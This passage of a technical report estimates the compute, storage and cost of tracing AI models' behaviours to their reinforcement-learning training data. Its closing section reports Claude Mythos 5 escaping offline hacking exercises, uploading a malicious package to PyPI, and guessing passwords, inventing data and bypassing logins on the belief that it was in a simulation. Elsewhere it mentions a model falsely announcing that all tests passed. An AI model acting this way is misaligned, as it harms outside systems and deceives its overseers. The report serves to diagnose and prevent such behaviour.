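3. Go back to a checkpoint with a fifth of the training left. From there, train three branches that each leave out one suspect and a control that keeps every environment.
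4. Repeat all four with three shared seeds.

Each of the 12 branches uses a fifth of the compute of a rerun, so together they use as much as 2.4 reruns. The index pass adds 0.3, for a total of 2.7 reruns, or about 313,000 GPU-hours. This is less than a hundredth of the compute needed to test every environment with three seeds, and it would occupy the 2,048 chips for about six and a half days.

The index pass is a small part of this total and easily saves more compute than it uses. Testing one environment with three short branches takes 0.6 of the compute of a rerun, so the pass is worth running if its ranking saves the developer, on average, half of one such test.

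If the gradient estimates are sound, each environment has enough rollouts for the group scores to be informative. In the earlier illustration, an average score of 0.01 from 10,000 rollouts could not be clearly distinguished from zero when attempts at the same task shared their errors. With 40,000 rollouts, the standard error falls from 0.008 to 0.004, so the same average would be distinguishable from zero, but only narrowly.

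With only three seeds for the retraining, a single suspect's average drop has to reach about 25 percentage points to be significant at the 5 percent threshold, if the paired drops again have a standard deviation of 0.10. If the noise is about the same for each suspect, the developer can estimate it from all 12 branches together, which lowers the required drop to about 14 points, or about 19 after correcting for testing three suspects.

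The late starting point is a larger problem. If an environment raised the rate of the behavior by 27 points steadily over the whole run, leaving it out for the last fifth would lower the rate by only about 5 points, and detecting that would take more than 30 pairs of branches. The plan works when the behavior grew mainly near the end, so the developer should first measure the behavior at several saved checkpoints and start the branches just before it began to rise. Branching halfway through training raises the total to 6.3 reruns, or 12.3 if the branches start from the beginning.

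The ranking should cover the same period as the branches, because an environment that produced the behavior early in training could have the highest total score and still show no effect in a late branch. For late branches, the developer can rank environments using only the rollouts from the last fifth of training, which take about 6,700 GPU-hours to index.

If the rate doesn't fall when any of the three suspected environments is removed, the cause may be another environment, several environments together, or an earlier stage of training. Testing each additional environment takes another 0.6 of a rerun, because the control and the index already exist.

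### Storage

Storing full gradients is still impractical. At two bytes per parameter, one rollout's gradient takes 600 GB, and 4 million take 2.4 exabytes. The table multiplies published sizes per example by the 4 million rollouts.

| What the developer keeps | Size per example or parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the rollouts | 4 bytes per token | 160 GB |
| EOGP, small records (32-billion-parameter model) | under 16 KB per example | 64 GB |
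| EOGP, larger records (same model) | 116 KB per example | 460 GB |
| LoRIF, small store (70 billion) | 94 KB per example | 380 GB |
| LoRIF, large store (70 billion) | 377 KB per example | 1.5 TB |
| LoGra (70 billion) | 513 KB per example | 2.1 TB |
| EK-FAC matrices | 3 to 5 numbers per parameter | 2 to 6 TB |
| One checkpoint with optimizer state | 14 bytes per parameter | 4.2 TB |

The stores would probably be larger for a 300-billion-parameter model. If the developer shrinks each side of a gradient matrix by the same factor as on Apertus-70B, LoGra's store grows in proportion to the number of parameters, to about 9 TB. LoRIF keeps two thin factors for each matrix, so its stores grow more slowly, to roughly 1 and 4 TB. The setting used in the 110-billion-parameter benchmark compresses gradients less and keeps 4.6 MB per sequence, or 18 TB for 4 million rollouts.

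EOGP also needs working space beyond what its small records take up. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the program first writes about 235 MB per example to disk, with 262,144 numbers for each weight matrix. It then compresses these numbers further in batches of about 11,000 examples, so each batch takes up 2.6 TB before the program can delete it. The matrices that hold the PCA directions take another 60 to 481 GB.

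Even so, the index, the text, a checkpoint and the working files fit on a handful of drives like the 7 TB one that Li and colleagues used. Compute is the limit in this example, because the 33,000 GPU-hours for the pass are much harder to provide than the storage.

Storage matters more for pretraining data because researchers split the text into short sequences, each with its own record. Ten trillion tokens in sequences of 512 make about 20 billion examples, whose records would take between 2 and 10 petabytes at the sizes published for Apertus-70B. Indexing that text would need 250 times as much compute as indexing the rollouts but about 5,000 times as much storage, because a rollout of 10,000 tokens takes as much compute as 20 short sequences and produces only one record.

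This comparison holds for stores as accurate as the ones researchers have built, but matching EK-FAC's accuracy could take far more space. In a GPT-2 test, Li and colleagues kept each compressed gradient matrix whole instead of storing two factors. At 10 MiB per example, a sixteenth of the full gradient, the LDS reached 0.388, close to EK-FAC's 0.394. A sixteenth of a gradient in the 300-billion-parameter model is 37.5 GB, so 4 million rollouts would take 150 petabytes.

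A large model may not need such a high fraction. With one pair of factors per matrix, LoRIF preserved 74 percent of the squared size of the attention gradients and 55 percent of that of the feed-forward gradients on Apertus-70B, compared with 38 and 30 percent on GPT-2. Li and colleagues caution that the two models also differ in design and data, so size may not be the reason. Nobody knows how much space a 300-billion-parameter model would need to match EK-FAC.

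### Changing the assumptions

The ratio of a rerun to an index pass depends mainly on how the developer trains the model. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, train language models with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm than GRPO, and make two passes over each batch of rollouts. PPO also trains a second model, the critic, to predict rewards, and often compares the policy with a frozen reference model. The table shows the effect of each change separately.

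| Assumption | Index pass, GPU-hours | Full rerun, GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 33,000 | 117,000 | 3.5 |
| Generation at full speed | 33,000 | 67,000 | 2 |
| Each rollout used for two updates | 33,000 | 167,000 | 5 |
| Critic and reference model of the same size | 33,000 | 183,000 | 5.5 |
| Chips idle half the time, waiting for environments | 33,000 | 233,000 | 7 |
| Rollouts of 100,000 tokens | 333,000 | 1,170,000 | 3.5 |
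| 30 billion parameters used per token | 3,300 | 11,700 | 3.5 |

Slow environments add time only to retraining, because an index pass reads saved rollouts and doesn't run tools or tests. If each rollout needed ten minutes of tests on a CPU, one rerun would take 667,000 CPU-hours on top of its GPU time. Tasks that call a paid service or change a live website may be impossible to repeat under the same conditions.

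Longer rollouts multiply the compute for both methods but not the storage. At 100,000 tokens, attention would also add noticeably to the figures in the table.

With GRPO, a group whose rollouts all earn the same reward has no gradient, so the developer can skip it in the index pass without changing any score. If a third of the groups qualify, this saves 11,000 GPU-hours. A rerun still has to generate those rollouts, because their rewards are unknown in advance. Indexing only the best- and worst-rewarded of the 16 attempts at each task would reduce the pass to about 4,200 GPU-hours, but the comparison between environments would be noisier.

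#### Mixture-of-experts models

If the model had 300 billion parameters but used only 30 billion per token, the index pass would take 3,300 GPU-hours. The checkpoint would still take up 4.2 TB.

Storage could become the limit before compute, because these methods save a separate record for every weight matrix and each expert has its own matrices. Suppose the model has 60 layers with 128 experts each and three matrices per expert, or about 23,000 expert matrices. A rollout of 10,000 tokens may use nearly all of them. Storing 64 × 64 numbers per matrix would then take about 190 MB per rollout, or 755 TB for 4 million rollouts. EOGP's larger records would take 24 TB, plus about the same again for the PCA directions.

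The software may also need changes. dattri-LLM separates the gradients of individual examples for standard layer types, but for any other trainable layer it records only one gradient for the whole batch. Many training programs combine all the experts of a layer into one block of parameters for speed. A developer using such a program would have to add support for that block before tracing individual rollouts. The large models in these measurements, from the Qwen, OLMo and Apertus families, were not mixtures of experts, so the accuracy of these methods on mixture-of-experts models is unknown.

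#### Indexing several checkpoints

Indexing all the rollouts at ten checkpoints to catch a habit while it is forming would take 333,000 GPU-hours, nearly as many as three reruns, and would require ten stores.

Indexing each rollout only at the checkpoint closest to when the model trained on it takes less compute and storage. The ten partial passes then add up to one full pass, with one store. This also fits reinforcement learning better, because each gradient comes from nearly the same model that produced the rollout. The developer has to compute each query's gradient at all ten checkpoints, which takes about five minutes of GPU time per query. The developer may also need to rescale the scores from different checkpoints before adding them up, since gradients tend to shrink as a behavior becomes more certain.

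#### Saving gradients during training

A developer can avoid the separate index pass by compressing and saving the gradients during training. If compression takes the same share of an index pass as it did for LoGra on an 8-billion-parameter model, this would add about 9,000 GPU-hours, or 8 percent of the original run.

When dattri-LLM records gradients this way, it indexes each one by a fingerprint of the rollout's text, so the developer can find it later even if the training program shuffled the data. If a run crashes, the gradients indexed so far remain readable. As a demonstration, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and, at every step, dropped the half of the batch whose gradients least matched those of a target task. The final perplexity on that task was 5.11 or lower in the better of two versions, compared with 6.31 when the model trained on everything.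 Liu and colleagues report that capturing the gradients added almost no overhead.

The savings depend on the attribution method. AdamW-influence was the most accurate method in the replay tests, but the more accurate of its two compact versions stores ten sets of 8,192 numbers per weight matrix. For a model with 560 weight matrices, like the 110-billion-parameter one, that is about 92 MB per rollout, or 370 TB for 4 million rollouts. The smaller version would take 23 TB.

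Shu and colleagues tested gradient scoring inside reinforcement learning. Their method, I-PPO, scores each rollout before the model trains on it by taking the dot product of the rollout's gradient with the average gradient of a fixed set of good solutions. It discards rollouts with negative scores and gives more weight to those with high scores.

On a model with 1 billion parameters, scoring took 0.12 seconds per rollout, or about a minute for each batch of 512. Training still finished sooner than with ordinary PPO. As the model improved, more rollouts had negative scores, so the updates became shorter, and training stopped once no rollouts with positive scores remained.

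I-PPO computes a full gradient for each rollout in a separate pass, so the 6ND formula puts the scoring at 50,000 GPU-hours. Multiplying the 0.12 seconds by 300 for the parameters gives 36 seconds per rollout and 40,000 GPU-hours in total, but this estimate is less reliable. The rollouts in that test were mostly answers to mathematics problems, probably far shorter than 10,000 tokens, and on such a small model much of the time goes into overhead that does not grow with model size.

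If the developer uses each rollout for two updates, the updates take 100,000 GPU-hours, and discarding half the rollouts with I-PPO would save only as much compute as the scoring uses. If the developer uses each rollout only once, discarding rollouts can never save enough compute to make up for the scoring, so any net saving would have to come from stopping the run early.

The results suggest that gradients contain useful information about rollouts. In tests on five models with up to 8 billion parameters, I-PPO usually scored higher than PPO, and discarding half the rollouts at random worked less well. Among rollouts with correct answers, those with negative scores more often reached the answer through faulty reasoning. But throughout training, I-PPO scores rollouts only by whether they move the model toward the good solutions. The paper doesn't describe a store that a developer could later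 search for the cause of an unexpected behavior. The program could create one with little extra compute by compressing and saving the gradients it already computes.

### Cost, accuracy and scale side by side

The accuracy figures in the table come from different tests, so they can't be ranked. Almost all of them also come from supervised training on ordinary text, not from rollouts.

| Method | Cost in the example, GPU-hours | Accuracy tested | Largest scale shown |
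|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the training records | about 40 for a model to read 10,000 selected rollouts | No retraining test | OpenAI's ChatGPT models |
| Leaving out every environment, three seeds | 35 million | Measures the effect directly, with noise between seeds | No published study of 100 environments; a planted behavior at 1.5 billion parameters |
| EK-FAC, gradients recomputed | 50,000 to 100,000 per batch of queries | LDS of 0.39 on GPT-2 small | 52 billion parameters; 110 billion with compression, on 512 sequences |
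| LoGra store | 33,000 once | LDS of 0.31 on GPT-2 small | 70 billion parameters, 3.8 million examples |
| LoRIF store | 33,000 to 37,000 once | LDS of 0.34 on GPT-2 small; correlation of 0.40 with removing single examples | 70 billion parameters, 3.8 million examples |
| EOGP store | 33,000 by formula; 51,000 B200 GPU-hours by measured speed | Higher LDS on GPT-2 than LoGra or LoRIF with equal storage | 32 billion parameters, 1,000 examples |
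| AdamW-influence, gradients saved in training | about 9,000 to save them, plus scoring | Correlation with replayed training of 0.85 on GPT-2 and 0.63 on OLMo-3-7B | 7 billion parameters, 512 sequences |
| I-PPO scoring | 50,000 during training | Better benchmark scores than PPO; no test of removing single rollouts | 8 billion parameters |
| Index pass and 12 short branches | 313,000 | Not tested as a whole | None |

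## What developers could afford to do routinely

In the 300-billion-parameter example, an index pass takes 33,000 H200 GPU-hours and a full rerun of the reinforcement learning takes 117,000. At rental prices from late November 2026, the pass costs about $227,000 and the rerun about $805,000.

### What a GPU-hour costs

Those amounts are based on an H200 rental price of $6.88 an hour on November 28, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). An H100 cost $2.95 an hour, although the two chips have the same rated speed and differ mainly in memory. The H200 price had risen 14.7 percent in a week, so a budget based on it could soon be out of date.

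The time an index pass takes depends mostly on how fast a chip does arithmetic, so a developer could run one on H100s for about $97,000 if they spread the model over more chips. The time it takes to generate rollouts depends more on how fast a chip loads the parameters. The H200 loads them faster than the H100, so the H100 prices in the table are probably too low for retraining.

| Step in the example | GPU-hours | At the H200 price | At the H100 price | Compared with one run |
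|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model reads 10,000 selected rollouts | 40 | $280 | $120 | 0.03% |
| Index pass | 33,000 | $227,000 | $97,000 | 28% |
| One branch over the last fifth | 23,300 | $160,000 | $69,000 | 20% |
| One full branch | 117,000 | $805,000 | $345,000 | 100% |
| Index pass and 12 short branches | 313,000 | $2.2 million | $920,000 | 2.7 runs |
| Halving search, three replicates per round | 2.5 million | $17 million | $7.4 million | 21 runs |
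| Leaving out every environment, three seeds | 35 million | $240 million | $103 million | 303 runs |

The price also depends on how the developer rents. In mid-October, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour on one price index, while advertised rates had a provisional median of $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Amazon charged $5.97 an hour for H100s reserved and paid for in advance, according to the October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). The same index pass could therefore cost from $90,000 to $197,000 on H100s.

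Compute is still much cheaper than in 2024, when Choe and colleagues quoted $4 an hour for an A100. An H100 does about three times as much work per hour as an A100, so their index pass for an 8-billion-parameter model would now cost about $55 instead of $240. But GPU rents have been rising again. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

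Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that AI token prices fell during 2026 while GPU rents rose. This favors searches in which a model reads rollouts, at least for a developer who buys the reading from another company. A gradient pass needs the traced model's own parameters, so the developer usually has to supply the chips.

Storage hardly affects the total. At Choe and colleagues' 2024 price of $0.03 per terabyte per hour, storing a terabyte for a year costs about $263. Flash memory has become more expensive since then, but even at three times that price, a 9 TB gradient store would cost about $7,100 a year, or 3 percent of the cost of the index pass on H200s.

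### How the example compares with published runs

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in *Nature* in 2025 that the reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model took about 101,000 GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. The later R1 model brought the total to 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. R1-Zero's training used 5.3 million rollouts, in 10,400 updates of 512 each. The whole run was close to the example in GPU-hours and rollouts, though the model uses only 37 billion parameters per token.

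If those rollouts averaged 8,000 tokens, an index pass would take about 4,400 GPU-hours by the 4ND formula. That is 4 percent of the R1-Zero run, compared with 28 percent in the example. The share is smaller because the real run took six to seven times as many GPU-hours as the example's assumptions imply. An index pass would avoid some causes of that extra time, such as chips waiting for the longest rollouts to finish, but not others, such as the less efficient use of chips that is often seen with mixture-of-experts models. If the pass ran at a third of the assumed speed, its share would rise to 13 percent.

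A branch repeats all of the run's inefficiencies, so the formulas probably understate how much more expensive retraining is than an index pass. At R1-Zero's rate, leaving out each of a hundred environments in turn, with three seeds for each, would take about 31 million GPU-hours and cost $90 million at the current H100 price.

Developers sometimes pay for large experiments to understand their training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the ScaleRL study by researchers at Meta and several universities, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare reinforcement-learning recipes, including 100,000 for a single run. That total is more than the 313,000 GPU-hours for an index pass and 12 short branches, and ScaleRL used newer, faster chips. The leading companies' current runs are probably larger than both of these 2025 examples.

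### Three levels of commitment

Suppose a developer does four major reinforcement-learning runs a year, each the size of the example, and finds two serious behaviors it can't explain. Suppose also that a researcher costs $500,000 a year including overhead, though pay at a leading company may be much higher.

The least expensive option is to keep the rollouts, their rewards and ten checkpoints from each run. For each run, the text takes up 160 GB and the checkpoints take up 42 TB. Storing all four runs for a year costs about $44,000, and twenty searches in which a model reads 10,000 selected rollouts add about $6,000. The largest cost is the half-time researcher who maintains the records and runs the searches. These resources are enough for an investigation like OpenAI's search for the source of the goblin metaphors, if the developer also records each reward separately.

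Adding an index pass for every run costs $908,000 a year in compute, plus about $9,500 to store the gradients. Queries add almost nothing to the cost. The developer also needs another researcher to design the queries, maintain the software and read the highest-ranked rollouts.

The most expensive commitment adds 12 branches for each of the two serious behaviors. The branches take 560,000 GPU-hours a year if they cover the last fifth of training, or 1.4 million if they start halfway through. Two more researchers are needed to run and interpret them.

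| Commitment | Added compute and storage per year | Added staff | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep rollouts, rewards and checkpoints | $50,000 | $250,000 | $300,000 |
| Also index every major run | $920,000 | $500,000 | $1.7 million |
| Also run branches for two serious behaviors | $3.9 million to $9.6 million | $1 million | $6.6 million to $12 million |

Keeping the records is inexpensive partly because it lets the developer postpone the index pass and run it only for models that turn out to have a problem. If two of the four models do, this halves the compute cost. The pass takes about 16 hours on 2,048 H200s, so postponing it adds little delay.

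Indexing every run makes more sense if the developer saves compressed gradients during training. This adds about $62,000 per run by the earlier estimate, and would cost less than building indexes only when they are needed if more than about one run in four later needs one. But the developer has to make that choice before training starts.

The branches are too expensive to run for every odd behavior. Even the short ones for two behaviors take more GPU-hours than the four original reinforcement-learning runs, which total 467,000. However, the year's branches would take between 4.5 and 11 percent as many GPU-hours as pretraining the model. Pretraining a 300-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 12.5 million GPU-hours by the 6ND formula, or $86 million at the H200 price.

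### Cluster time and release dates

Rental prices may understate the cost of tracing for a developer whose own chips are all in use. SemiAnalysis reports that in early 2026, on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, and customers who had it would not give it up. A developer with no spare chips could not easily rent more for an investigation and would have to delay other training.

Brokers told The Information that some startups may have committed to more servers than they now need (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). For these companies, an index pass on idle chips costs only the rent they could have collected.

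The time before the next release, 49 days for GPT-5.5, limits the choice as much as money does. On 2,048 H200s, an index pass and 12 branches take 6.5 days if the branches cover the last fifth of training and 15 days if they cover the last half. Either would leave several weeks to choose queries, read rollouts and repair an environment. The halving search would take about 50 days on the same chips.

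But as in the goblin case, the developer needs an answer before the next model's training starts. To get one in time, it has to start investigating when employees first notice the behavior, possibly before anyone knows whether it is serious. At that stage, a records search that costs a few hundred dollars is easy to approve, but a set of branches that costs two million dollars probably isn't.

### Is the index pass worth its price?

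Li and colleagues, who developed LoRIF, wrote in January 2026 that it makes gradient-based attribution "practical at frontier scale". Their own measurements support this claim on cost. Preparing the larger gradient store for the 70-billion-parameter model took 400 H200 GPU-hours, which would cost about $2,750 at the November price. But in their comparison of methods, they rate LoRIF's scalability as good and its accuracy as only fair, no better than that of earlier influence functions. They rate accuracy as good only for methods that follow the training process or repeat it many times.

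Progress roughly matches a June 2024 forecast that efficient and accurate attribution tools for the largest language models would arrive between mid-2026 and mid-2029, with an upfront cost on par with pretraining. That cost estimate still holds for a search of the pretraining data, because the compute required, 4ND, is two-thirds of that used in training. For the 300-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens, the search would cost about $57 million. Searching only the reinforcement-learning data costs far less.

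The forecast was also right that compressed gradients would suit fine-tuning data first. By December 2026, researchers had made the tools efficient enough for a 70-billion-parameter model and millions of examples, but they had not shown that the tools were accurate at that size, which was already the main uncertainty in 2024.

Some newer methods are faster. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) traces a behavior to a direction in the model's internal representations instead of to individual test outputs. It found that simple approximations matched or beat standard influence functions and ran more than 20 times as fast, but became less accurate when the data differed substantially. The saving over an index pass would be smaller, since a forward pass alone takes half as much compute as an index pass.

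Skeptics doubt whether the rankings are good enough to pay for. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that researchers need other ways to identify influential examples. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published more detailed evidence from a controlled evaluation. For each grammatical pattern or fact in their retraining tests, they counted how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained it.

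The best attribution method scored 86 percent on sentences like "There are few cars". The best results were at most 51 percent for word order in questions and for words such as "anymore", which usually need a negation. For choosing between "himself" and "herself", the best attribution score was only 30 percent, while the BM25 keyword search scored 100 percent. For facts, the best attribution score was 35 percent with one collection of training text and 26 percent with Wikipedia.

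K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar did best on facts, while plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. For "himself" and "herself", models trained on less text gave better rankings than models trained on more. Developers therefore can't assume a method that worked for one behavior in a small model will work for another behavior in a large one.

Most of the highest-ranked sentences that lacked the grammatical pattern contained something related to it. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts, the relation was often weak. With Wikipedia and K-FAC, 66 percent of the top ten mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, and 19 percent mentioned both. Some were fragments, such as a place name and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues think these fragments ranked highly because all gradients were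 scaled to the same length, which gives a single mention more weight in a short text.

The averages were more encouraging than the individual rankings. In most combinations of pattern, method and amount of training data, sentences with the pattern had more influence on average than sentences without it. This supports using an index to compare environments instead of picking out single rollouts. But K-FAC did not show this difference for "himself" and "herself", so averaging does not always correct the scores.

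The evaluation also suggests that queries work better when they contrast two statements. The researchers ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct sentence and on a nearly identical incorrect one. For two of the four grammatical patterns, ranking by the correct sentence alone was not enough. To trace the false announcement that all tests passed, a developer could rank rollouts by their influence on that announcement minus their influence on an honest statement that the model did not run the tests. This requires only one more query gradient, which takes seconds to compute.

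All of this evidence comes from GPT-2-type models trained on ordinary text, with one seed for each amount of training data. It doesn't show how well the methods work on reinforcement learning, where Nautiyal's small experiment found that rankings of rollouts changed between seeds and batches. Before paying $908,000 a year for indexing, a developer could run a better test by planting a behavior in 40 training runs. Each run of the 8-billion-parameter branch from the earlier example would take about 37 H100 GPU-hours and cost $110. Even if slow generation made each run five times as expensive, all 40 would cost $22,000.

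### What developers have disclosed

The most detailed public attempt in 2026 to trace a model's behavior to its training followed security incidents at Anthropic. During hacking exercises that were supposed to have no internet access, Claude models reached and attacked real systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and investigated whether reinforcement learning had caused it.

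Researchers used a model to search Mythos 5's training rollouts for milder versions of the behavior. It flagged 3.4 percent of rollouts early in training and 2.0 percent late. Because the rate did not rise, Anthropic concluded that its environments do not directly encourage biased reasoning. This is only moderate evidence, since a few environments could reward biased reasoning while others discourage it. Comparing rewards within each task, as OpenAI did for goblins, would test more directly whether the environments encourage it.

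A narrower search found that in about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training rollouts, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. These rollouts were concentrated in tasks where the model operated a computer through its screen. When flaws in some of these tasks made the intended solution unavailable, the model guessed passwords, invented data or bypassed logins. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of the environments where it saw such behavior, mostly because of its regular monitoring. In the example's 4 million rollouts, 0.025 percent would be 1,000, few enough for a small team to read.

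The company also compared two branches from the same checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning. One became Mythos 5, and the other trained on more environments designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that reward the model for stopping. Each model went through 12 test scenarios five times, and a grader scored its biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The average was about 5.2 at the shared checkpoint, 4.1 for Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the other branch. The 12 scenarios show how the behavior varies between situations, but measuring how it varies between training runs would require repeating the training with different seeds.

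A lack of replicate runs affected a decision before Mythos 5's release. Anthropic had trained one version with a few early environments of this kind and another without them. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation the company had seen between past runs. Employees found that version more usable, so it became Mythos 5. The company now considers removing the environments a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. The chosen version also differed from the other in having new rewards that penalized unnecessary clarifying questions.

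More replicates might have shown whether the alignment difference was real. In the 300-billion-parameter example, training two more seeds of each version from the halfway point would take as much compute as two full runs and cost about $1.6 million. To find out which change was responsible, the developer would also have to train a version with only one of the changes.

Despite these searches and comparisons, Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. It has had more success finding flawed environments than proving which of them produced a particular behavior.

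Anthropic already reads rollouts and other transcripts on a scale comparable to an index pass. To check for further incidents, it scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. If those averaged 10,000 tokens and the reviewing model used 300 billion parameters per token, the review would have taken about 38,000 H200 GPU-hours, slightly more than the index pass in the example. That would cost about $264,000 at the November price.

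Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a budget for tracing behaviors to training data, and no other developer is known to have published one. Both companies have described searching training records and comparing models, but they have not reported the GPU-hours or staff time for either method.
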